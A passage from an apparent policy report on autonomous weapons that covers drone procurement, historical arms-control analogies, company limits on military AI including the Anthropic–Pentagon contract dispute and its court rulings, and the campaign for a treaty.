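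Russia also builds drones in very large numbers. President Putin said in 2025 that the army had received more than 1.5 million the year before, a figure that outsiders cannot check. Russia's best-known type, the Geran, usually flies to coordinates entered before launch. Ukrainian military intelligence examined captured examples of a newer drone, the V2U, and said in 2025 that it uses onboard AI to search for and select targets. The killings at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July 2026 are consistent with a shift toward such weapons. Russia, which did most to keep prohibitions out of the November mandate, is therefore using weapons that prohibitions might cover.

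### Buyers that want international rules

Germany's governing parties promised in their coalition agreements of 2018 and 2021 to work for an international ban on weapons that escape human control, but in November 2026 Germany did not ask for a binding protocol, so its support for a treaty is qualified. In February 2026 the budget committee of the German parliament approved first orders, together worth more than €500 million, for strike drones from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark Defence. Helsing advertises that its HX-2 drone can find and attack a target without a continuous data link, and that a human stays involved in critical decisions.

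A government can sincerely want a treaty and still buy such drones, because most treaty proposals would regulate them without banning them. Germany would contradict itself if its soldiers used the drones without an operator's approval, which the hardware apparently allows. Austria, which leads the diplomatic campaign for a treaty, ordered 36 anti-drone gun turrets in 2024 that find and track targets automatically. Few states, even among the treaty's sponsors, would support a rule that prohibited such defences.

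### Stocks and industries become interests

Buying weapons can affect a later rule by creating groups that would lose from it. In the United States, these include military personnel as well as arms makers. The Pentagon intended Replicator to speed up the growth of a domestic drone industry, and Hegseth has ordered new career paths for "autonomous warfighters" in every military department. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, will help direct a project on the future of warfare. In Europe, Ukrainian and German companies signed at least seven agreements in April 2026, several of them for joint ventures to build drones, according to *Ukraine signs deals with Germany, displays domestically produced weapons* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026). A factory in Germany gives German politicians a new reason to care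 about a ban.

Stockpiles of drones probably give governments less reason to oppose a treaty than stockpiles of mines or shells do. An American general, Steven Whitney, said in April that drones now evolve "in a timeframe of weeks", so a government that gave up this year's models would lose little. But the factories, trained people and software last much longer. Some manufacturers, however, could gain from a treaty. If a company already builds operator approval into its drones, a treaty could force its rivals to do the same.

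### Does practice make norms?

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, political scientists in Denmark, argue in a 2018 article and a later book that armies make norms when they design, test and use weapons. By a norm they mean a shared sense of what is appropriate, which may never appear in a legal text. This process is less visible than the one that research on international norms usually follows, in which campaigners propose a standard, diplomats debate it and states sign an agreement.

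The argument applies to human control roughly as follows. An army automates part of a decision because the threat arrives too fast for a person to handle. An operator stays in the chain but has less to do. The army then writes its training and manuals as if this smaller role were normal, and other armies buy or copy the system. When diplomats finally ask what human control requires, the systems already in service have set the standard, though nobody decided to lower it or had a public occasion to object.

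Their main evidence is air defence, where armies have used systems that can detect, track and fire at incoming aircraft and missiles with little human input for decades. Bode and Tom Watts examined more than two dozen of them in a 2021 study. They concluded that operators had turned from controllers into supervisors who often lacked three things they needed:

- an understanding of how the system reaches its conclusions
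- enough knowledge of the surrounding situation
- time to question what the system proposes

The American Patriot system is the best-known example. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot. A person had formal control in both cases, but a Pentagon advisory board found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

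The evidence shows that human control can weaken while the official description stays the same, but it is less clear whether a new norm has formed. A habit becomes a norm when people think it is right, or at least acceptable, and treat departures from it as faults. After the Patriot accidents, the same advisory board recommended changes to how the system operated, which suggests that insiders saw the operators' passivity as a defect. Similarly, in customary international law, a practice creates law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires or permits it.

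Air defence may also be a poor guide to other weapons. Its targets are mostly missiles and aircraft, it often protects a fixed site, and a few seconds' hesitation can be fatal. Armies might accept light supervision there and insist on more when a drone hunts vehicles in a town. Bode and Huelss could reasonably see the American directive's exemption for supervised air defences as practice becoming a rule, because it matches what existing systems already did. But the exemption does not extend that practice to most other autonomous weapons.

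More human involvement doesn't always help. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members, under great stress, reported that it was diving. States have also sometimes banned weapons that nearly everyone used. Most armies stocked anti-personnel mines when more than 120 governments signed the treaty against them in 1997.

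The mine treaty's supporters, though, wrote it without the countries that objected. The CCW works by consensus, so a government that already uses a weapon can block any definition of human control that its weapon would fail. Bode and Huelss's argument is therefore more convincing about the Geneva talks than about treaties in general.

The war in Ukraine will test the argument harder than air defence did. Commanders on both sides want drones that keep attacking when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and they are learning by trial and error how much control to give up. The practical standard will be that a person chooses the target if armies elsewhere copy drones that finish an attack a pilot started, or that a person chooses the area and the kind of target if they copy the V2U. Delegates who reopen the phrase "human judgement and control" in 2028 will be debating weapons that several armies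 have used for years.

### What else explains the buying

Governments could buy more autonomous weapons because a treaty looks less likely. Other causes could also increase purchases, but in different places and at different times.

| Cause | Where purchases should rise most | When |
|---|---|---|
| A war | Countries in or near the fighting, whatever they think of a treaty | As the fighting starts or intensifies |
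| A rival's build-up | Countries with a particular rival in mind | After the rival expands its forces |
| Cheaper technology | Nearly everywhere, above all in disposable weapons | As prices fall |
| A fading treaty | Countries that would have joined it, above all in costly weapons that a ban would make useless | After bad news from Geneva |

The most obvious date for testing whether stalled talks affect the buying and deployment of weapons is 17 December 2021, when the review conference ended without a negotiating mandate. But Russia invaded Ukraine ten weeks later, so either event could explain a jump in 2022.

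Later decisions are a better test of whether fear of a ban holds governments back. Support for negotiating on the Geneva draft grew quickly between September 2025 and March 2026, so governments with that fear should have become more cautious. Instead Germany approved its strike drones, Ukraine doubled the value of its contracts and the Pentagon prepared its record request. A rush to buy before a rule arrived might explain some of this, but Ukraine needed the drones at the front immediately, and the United States had no intention of joining a treaty.

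The new American command offers a small test of whether the November failure in Geneva sped up a state's plans. On 30 September Hegseth set 1 October 2027 as the target for establishing it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November, nine days after the review conference ended, kept the same date for the command's first operational capability. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress passes no legislation. The failure did not visibly speed anything up, which is what the purchase formula predicts for a state that can stay out of any treaty.

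Ordinary military budgets change slowly, however. An order that a ministry places in 2026 may reflect a plan from 2023, so simply comparing the dates of talks and orders can miss a real effect. Ukraine is the exception, because drones in stock there reach units in about nine days. It could adjust its purchases to news within weeks, but a country fighting for survival is also the least likely to care about a possible treaty.

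Comparing treaty supporters with opponents should work better, provided they face similar threats. Ireland and New Zealand strongly support a treaty, but they have small forces and no hostile neighbour, so low purchases there would prove little. It would be more useful to compare European countries that are a similar distance from Russia but take different positions in Geneva. If the supporters among them order noticeably more large, long-lived autonomous systems in 2027 and 2028 than the others, expectations about the treaty probably affect purchases. The data are poor because budgets do not separate autonomous weapons from piloted ones.

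Ministries all give reasons other than the Geneva talks for buying these weapons. American officials justified Replicator by China's advantage in "mass" and by what they had learned from Ukraine, and Whitney and Hegseth cited Ukraine again in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and how slowly the armed forces absorb battlefield lessons. In *Game of drones* (2025), the Warsaw think tank OSW explains that Kyiv sees drones as a way to offset Russia's superior artillery. Cost also comes up in Reuters's *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), which describes a shift from expensive conventional weapons to cheaper AI-driven ones.

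None of these statements mentions a treaty. That is only weak evidence that the stalled talks played no part, because a minister asking parliament for money has no reason to add that the law probably won't forbid the purchase. Legal reviews of new weapons would be better evidence, particularly in countries such as Norway that tell reviewers to consider future rules, but governments seldom publish them. Still, the stated reasons and the timing make the war by far the best explanation for the rise so far. For the United States, rivalry with China also matters. Any effect of the stall is more likely to appear in the next few years, among treaty supporters that buy expensive systems.

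### Nuclear tests before the test ban

Governments have behaved much as the theory predicts when a rule has been close. France suspended its nuclear tests in 1992. Negotiations on a complete test ban began in January 1994, and in May 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty set 1996 as the deadline for finishing them. A month later France's new president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would conduct up to eight more tests and then sign the ban. It carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996. China tested within days of the May decision and three more times before the end of July 1996, when it announced a moratorium. The UN General Assembly adopted the test ban treaty that September.

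The treaty prohibited nuclear explosions but let states keep their warheads and everything they had learned from testing. The results of a test in 1995 would therefore still be useful after the ban, just as a weapon would be under a treaty that let states keep existing stocks. France wanted to confirm the design of a new warhead and collect data for the computer simulations that would replace tests after the ban.

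The French case is stronger evidence than the Chinese one. France went from no tests in more than four years to six in five months, while China's pace hardly changed, since it had also tested twice in 1990, twice in 1992 and twice in 1994. But France's change of president mattered too. François Mitterrand had kept the suspension while the negotiations were already under way, and Chirac ended it within weeks of taking office. The tests also lost France a good deal of goodwill, with riots in Tahiti and boycotts of French wine, and Chirac stopped two tests short of his limit.

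The United States had the same opportunity, since a 1992 law allowed it up to fifteen more tests before the end of September 1996, but President Clinton extended a moratorium instead. The Americans had already carried out more than a thousand tests, so they had much less to learn from another than the French, who had carried out about two hundred.

A near deadline is most likely to make a state rush if the state still wants something the rule will forbid and can keep the benefit afterwards. Many buyers of autonomous weapons want more of them, but the Geneva talks have never set a date for a binding rule. The rejected plan for a draft protocol by the end of 2028 would have come closest. If it had passed, early purchases would have been worth watching for, especially if negotiators had started to discuss exemptions for existing weapons.

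### Fissile material while the talks were blocked

The opposite case is the proposed ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need, which has been repeatedly delayed. The UN General Assembly called for such a treaty in 1993, and the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995 but has never held sustained negotiations. Pakistan has been the main obstacle since 2009.

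Production in South Asia continued throughout. Pakistan had one reactor making plutonium for weapons at Khushab in the late 1990s and four by about 2015. Independent estimates put its stock of this plutonium at roughly 100 kilograms in 2010 and about half a tonne in the early 2020s. India also kept producing, and said it supported a treaty but would not stop until one existed. By most estimates, each country had well under 100 nuclear warheads in 2010 and about 170 to 180 by 2025.

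Much of the causation runs from the build-up to the stall. Pakistan blocked the talks because it wanted to go on producing fissile material. It argued that India had larger stocks, and that a 2008 decision to let India buy foreign nuclear fuel freed India's own uranium for weapons. Pakistan was very unlikely to join a cut-off treaty that other states concluded without it, so the stall did not free it from a rule it would otherwise have obeyed. The stall is more likely to have affected India, which might have joined if Pakistan and China had, but India's rivalry with both gives it ample reason to produce anyway.

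By 1996, four other nuclear powers, Britain, France, Russia and the United States, had announced that they no longer produced fissile material for weapons, though no treaty required them to stop. They already had far more than they needed from the Cold War. Countries with small stocks increased theirs during the same blocked talks, so the size of the stocks explains the difference much better than the talks do.

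Pakistan's objection also shows that the treatment of existing stocks can cause a stall. The proposed mandate covered future production and left open whether the treaty would apply to existing material. In Pakistan's view, a ban on future production alone would have made India's lead permanent. A treaty that let armies keep the autonomous weapons they already had would put late starters in the same position, and in the CCW any one of those states could block the treaty until it had caught up.

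## Company pledges and contract limits on military AI

Armies now buy much of their AI from companies whose main customers are civilians, and some of these companies restrict how soldiers may use it. These restrictions differ in who can enforce them, though people call them all self-regulation.

- **A public pledge** is a promise to the world, such as never to build weapons. Shareholders or consumers might sue over a misleading statement, but that would be hard to win over a promise about weapons. In practice the enforcers are employees who resign, customers who leave and journalists who notice.
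- **A usage policy** is a list of forbidden uses that a company attaches to its product. The company enforces it, usually by closing accounts, and can rewrite it overnight. It also has to see what customers are doing, which it often can't when an army runs the software on classified networks.
- **A contract clause** binds both sides, and neither can change it alone. Under American law, however, a supplier that sued the government over a breach would normally win money, not an order to stop. The government can also end most contracts when it likes.

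A company's usage policy becomes a contract clause when the buyer agrees to it. The limits in the best-known dispute became part of a Pentagon contract this way. People hit by a weapon cannot enforce any of these limits.

### Promises that asked for a treaty

Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of uncrewed vehicles, promised in August 2014 not to build autonomous weapons, three months after the CCW's first informal meeting on the subject. It was the first robotics company to do so. It kept its military customers for work such as logistics and reconnaissance, but said it valued its ethics above possible revenue. It also called for an international ban.

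In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, urged the CCW to act. They regretted that the expert group's first meeting had been cancelled because a few states had not paid their dues. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, published a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations signed, including Google DeepMind. The signatories called for strong international laws and, because none existed, offered the pledge as the standard they would keep in the meantime.

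Google adopted its limits on military AI in response to staff protests. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people. Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

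In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Clearpath and the Chinese company Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They argued that armed robots would damage public trust in all the others, a reasonable concern for companies that hope to sell robots to warehouses. They did not object to the technologies that governments already used for defence. In 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog firing a rifle in a military exercise. It resembled a Unitree model, but Unitree said that it did not sell to the army. That could be true even if the robot was Unitree's, because an army can buy a commercial robot through someone else and add the rifle itself.

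### The limits loosen, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase but kept its ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. The Intercept first reported the change. OpenAI said it wanted broad principles that were easy to apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency secure software. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones.

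Google went further in February 2025 and deleted its whole list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that a global competition for AI leadership was under way, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Google DeepMind had signed the 2018 pledge, but that did not prevent the deletion. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. The promise about international law would mean more if there were a treaty on autonomous weapons.

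By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

### The case against company limits

Arms companies have mostly avoided such pledges, and some argue that no company should make them. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces, criticised Google's withdrawal from Maven in The Washington Post in 2019, writing that technology executives should not make policy. Palantir later took on Maven work. Palmer Luckey of Anduril asked in 2026 whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Microsoft, a large civilian company, has made a similar argument. When its employees objected in 2019 to a contract for army headsets, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected.

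One objection to company limits is that executives such as Google's Sundar Pichai are unelected, and a company that can forbid a weapon can also use that power for worse purposes. This objection is strongest where a legislature has set a limit that the company wants to replace with its own. Legislatures have mostly set no limits on autonomous weapons, and the main American rule is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite itself. Arms companies also sell to unelected governments. In 2025 Anduril agreed on a joint venture with EDGE, a state-owned arms maker in the United Arab Emirates, where voters do not choose the rulers. The German company Helsing promises to sell only to democracies, which is more consistent with deferring to elected governments, but that promise is also a voluntary company limit.

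### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted to sell to the military while keeping some limits. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute arose, mostly from undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for them, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still forbidding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It could not enforce either restriction technically, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". While the policy was in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after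 18 months of vetting and then signed the July 2025 agreement.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision, promising "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

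Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, for different reasons. It objected to autonomous warfare mainly on technical grounds, arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. That objection would no longer apply if a later model were good enough, although the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for "bright red lines" in a January essay. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, so a legal use could still do harm.

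Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and said that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, and take Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon needs it.

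Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that today's technology could not safely handle some uses. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

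OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement that night. The wording it later published lets the Pentagon use its systems for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That clause depends on the Pentagon's own rules, which do not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI also said that it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and staff involved, which may restrain the Pentagon more than the clause does. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, but he was right that a limit based on existing policy adds little to it.

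### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth's formal determination of 3 March relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers similar acts by "any person". Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so the case there has run alongside the one before Judge Rita Lin in California.

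| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Temporarily blocked the designation and the president's order |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | California district court | Ruled for Anthropic on almost all claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law, by two votes to one |

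Lin found in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied section 3252. The Pentagon had justified the designation with a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. By August, the government had backed away from the claim that the company had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. Michael had also emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say "I think we are very close here". He is unlikely to have written that if he believed the company was a saboteur.

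The D.C. Circuit gave the government more latitude. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the 2018 law does not require a hostile motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but it quotes the opinion at length.

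In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). Her reading fits the statute's purpose better, since Congress listed "manipulate" after sabotage and malicious code. The majority also has a point, because a commander who can't use a system loses just as much when the supplier is open about the reason.

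Both final rulings stand, so Lin's judgment removes the section 3252 designation but the exclusion under the 2018 law remains. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three pro-executive panel rulings in major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

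The exclusion is narrower than Hegseth announced. The Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers or as a tool for writing military software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

The Pentagon had shifted 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September, according to the Pentagon's technology chief in Constantin (2026), *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. It expected to finish by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Even a complete victory in court would not bring the work back to Anthropic, since Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Anthropic's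 clause kept its own product out of some uses for about two years, but it did not apply to the products that replaced it.

### May a supplier limit lawful military use?

Like Karp and Luckey, the government argues partly from democratic authority. In this view, Congress and the president decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier that forbids something lawful is overruling them. Hegseth put it more harshly, accusing Anthropic of wanting "veto power" over military operations.

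It also has a practical argument. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, that an AI supplier makes operations uncertain when it reserves control over lawful uses. As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

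The practical argument against contract limits deserves more weight than Anthropic's supporters tend to give it. Claude would not have shut down in a battle, but officers are supposed to obey their contracts. For example, an operator might have ten seconds to reject a target that software has proposed. Diplomats have failed for more than ten years to settle whether that counts as autonomous warfare, and a commander should not have to settle it by phoning Anthropic. A clause that defined the forbidden use precisely would largely remove this objection, and the two sides were still exchanging drafts when Hegseth made his determination.

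The government's argument from trust is weaker, because it applies to every supplier's models and supports Anthropic's reason for the weapons limit. Government lawyers said in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, had similarly said in May that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). If the department cannot evaluate such a model, it can hardly certify, as its own directive requires, that a weapon running on it works as anticipated.

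At most, these arguments justify buying from another supplier. The Pentagon could have declined to renew the contract, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. Using a label meant for saboteurs makes it riskier for other suppliers to insist on contract limits, because they can see the consequences of refusing. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

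The White House issued NSPM-11, the June memorandum that sets terms for the military's AI suppliers, ten weeks after Lin's injunction, while the court was still protecting one of those suppliers. The memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable" and "controllable". Anthropic can cite the first requirement because it says that Claude is not reliable enough to run a weapon on its own, and the Pentagon can cite the second because it objects to a supplier deciding what its systems may do.

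### Did the fading treaty weaken the limits?

In models of voluntary limits, a company restrains itself to head off a binding rule, so its limits should weaken as the rule becomes less likely. The dates fit this prediction badly. After the December 2021 review conference failed to open negotiations, the next prominent company move was the robot makers' new promise, ten months later. OpenAI loosened its policy in January 2024, two months after the CCW gave its expert group a more ambitious mandate. Google deleted its list in February 2025, while support for negotiating was growing. Neither OpenAI nor Google mentioned the Geneva talks when explaining its change.

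The early pledges do not fit the motive the models assume either. Clearpath, the founders of 2017 and the signatories of 2018 all asked for a treaty, whereas companies with that motive would be expected to avoid one. Their request makes sense if they had already given up the business, because a treaty would then cost them nothing and would bind their competitors. They also had little law to head off, since the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin notes, and the United States had no comparable statute.

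The models' prediction that limits should weaken before they disappear holds up better than the rest. OpenAI narrowed its ban before it accepted use for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. But growing demand from armies would produce the same sequence, so it does little to show which explanation is right.

Revenue explains part of the change. Language models had few military uses in 2018 and many by 2024, so a pledge to avoid military work meant giving up more revenue. But $200 million is small compared with what these companies spend on data centres, and Anthropic gave up its share and risked losing far more. Competition probably mattered as much. Hegseth could tell Amodei that other vendors had raised no objection, and OpenAI signed within hours. If only one company refuses, it loses the contract and the military can still get the technology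 from a competitor.

Employee pressure clearly led Google to adopt its limits in 2018, and the weakening of that pressure may help explain why Google dropped them. Google dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests over a cloud contract with Israel. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Their employers still did business with the Pentagon. Customers seem to have rewarded Anthropic a little. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision.

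The change of government in January 2025 explains the later part of this trend better than the earlier part, because OpenAI had already changed its policy under President Biden. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI when he took office, and Google deleted its list two weeks later. American policy also loosened in areas unrelated to the Geneva talks. The Commerce Department issued broad export controls on AI chips and models in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would rescind them, citing the burden on industry (Gupta and Reddie, 2026, *The LLM Mirage*). The new administration also explains the demand for "any lawful use", which came from a defence secretary and which no company would have faced under the earlier contracts.

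Together these causes explain most of what the stalled talks might otherwise explain. The failure of November 2026 is a better test of whether stalled talks affect company policies, because those policies were already public when it happened. But two weeks is too little time for companies to change them, and few limits remain to loosen.

The talks affect companies more directly through contracts that allow any lawful use, under which the law sets the only limit. If a state joined a protocol that banned certain autonomous weapons, its existing contracts of this kind would exclude them at once, and no company would have to refuse. Without a protocol, the only limits are the law of war and national rules. The stall therefore matters more for contracts in countries like Germany, which might join a treaty, than for American ones. The Senate committee's draft, which would write a requirement for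 human judgment into American law, would limit the Pentagon's contracts in the same way, even without a treaty.

A strict pledge by every maker of large language models would still not cover most of the autonomous weapons now in use. According to Gupta and Reddie, Ukraine's drones use modest chips to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. Many companies can build such models, and most of those companies are in the arms business.

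### Do private rules weaken support for public ones?

Pledges could also affect the talks by persuading people that a treaty is unnecessary. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested a similar idea for environmental rules in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), using survey experiments with voters, activists and government officials in the United States. When companies adopted even fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes, all three groups became less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

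The result for activists and officials is the most worrying, because they know the subject and might be expected to recognise a weak promise. But it is also consistent with good judgment. If companies have already removed part of the harm, a strict law has less left to achieve, and a reasonable official may decide that it is no longer worth the burden it imposes. The experiments show that voluntary programmes can reduce demand for rules, but not that the public ends up worse off.

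The finding applies only partly to autonomous weapons. The effect was strongest when pledges covered a whole industry, which pledges on autonomous weapons have never done, and the arms makers have visibly stayed out. Voluntary environmental programmes also cut the pollution that worries people, whereas a promise by Google or Clearpath leaves the army free to buy from someone else. And the people surveyed could influence their own government's laws, but the states that blocked a treaty in November already thought one unnecessary, and none of them gave company pledges as its reason.

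Public opposition to lethal autonomous weapons did not visibly fall after Google's principles and the Future of Life pledge. Ipsos polls for campaigners found that 56% of people across 23 countries opposed these weapons in 2017, 61% across 26 countries in December 2018, after both commitments, and 61% across 28 countries two years later. This is only a rough comparison, because the countries differ between polls and opposing a weapon doesn't necessarily mean demanding a treaty.

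Voluntary texts that governments sign are more likely to have the effect. The American-led declaration on military AI covers many states, uses treaty language and comes from officials whom other officials trust, so a foreign ministry could cite it as proof that someone is dealing with the problem. No experiment has tested whether this happens.

The Anthropic dispute may have increased the demand for public rules. It drew the attention of voters and judges to two specific uses of AI and showed how little American law addressed either. The Senate committee approved its language on human judgment three months after the designation, but the dispute was not the only cause, since the Democrats behind most of that language had wanted such rules for years. Still, a company's limit is unlikely to convince people that the matter is settled when the government publicly punishes the company for it.

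## Campaigners, willing states and the choice to leave a blocked forum

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have had to keep pressing their case through thirteen years of meetings. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that has done most of this campaigning, began in April 2013, seven months before the CCW agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. It has since changed both its demands and where it pursues them. Since 2021, some of its members have argued that states that want a treaty should negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions.

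### How the campaign adapted

At first the coalition wanted a complete ban on developing, making and using fully autonomous weapons. The demand was easy to explain and had a precedent in the ban on blinding lasers, but governments took it up slowly. By 2020 about 30 had endorsed some kind of ban, including China, which wanted to ban only the weapons' use.

In November 2019 the coalition circulated a different proposal, for a treaty that would ban some weapons and set obligations for the rest. Its explanatory paper, by Docherty (2020) of Human Rights Watch and Harvard, lists three kinds of requirement for meaningful human control. The operator must have enough understanding and time to decide. The technology must be predictable and reliable, and must let a person intervene. There must be limits on where and for how long the weapon operates. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the coalition,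 was soon proposing to ban systems that inherently lack human control and systems that target people, and to regulate everything else.

The change probably gained more than it gave up, since governments with automatic air defences could now support the proposal. By October 2026, 130 countries had signalled support for a treaty, according to Løvold. That number is not strictly comparable with the number supporting a ban, because supporting a treaty commits a government to less. Some of the 2019 requirements also reached the Geneva draft, including predictability and reliability, which American and Russian diplomats removed in September.

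Counting supporters became one of the coalition's main tools. A public list shows an undecided foreign ministry that it would have company, and makes it awkward for a listed government to change its mind quietly. But the counts measure different commitments, and the number falls from 130 to about a dozen as the commitment becomes more definite. The coalition's midweek tally during the November conference carried the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although the 98 included governments that were only open to negotiating one. The September list of 76 grew out of a joint statement offering to negotiate "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research, so it doesn't show support for leaving that forum. Only about a dozen states backed a one-year deadline in November.

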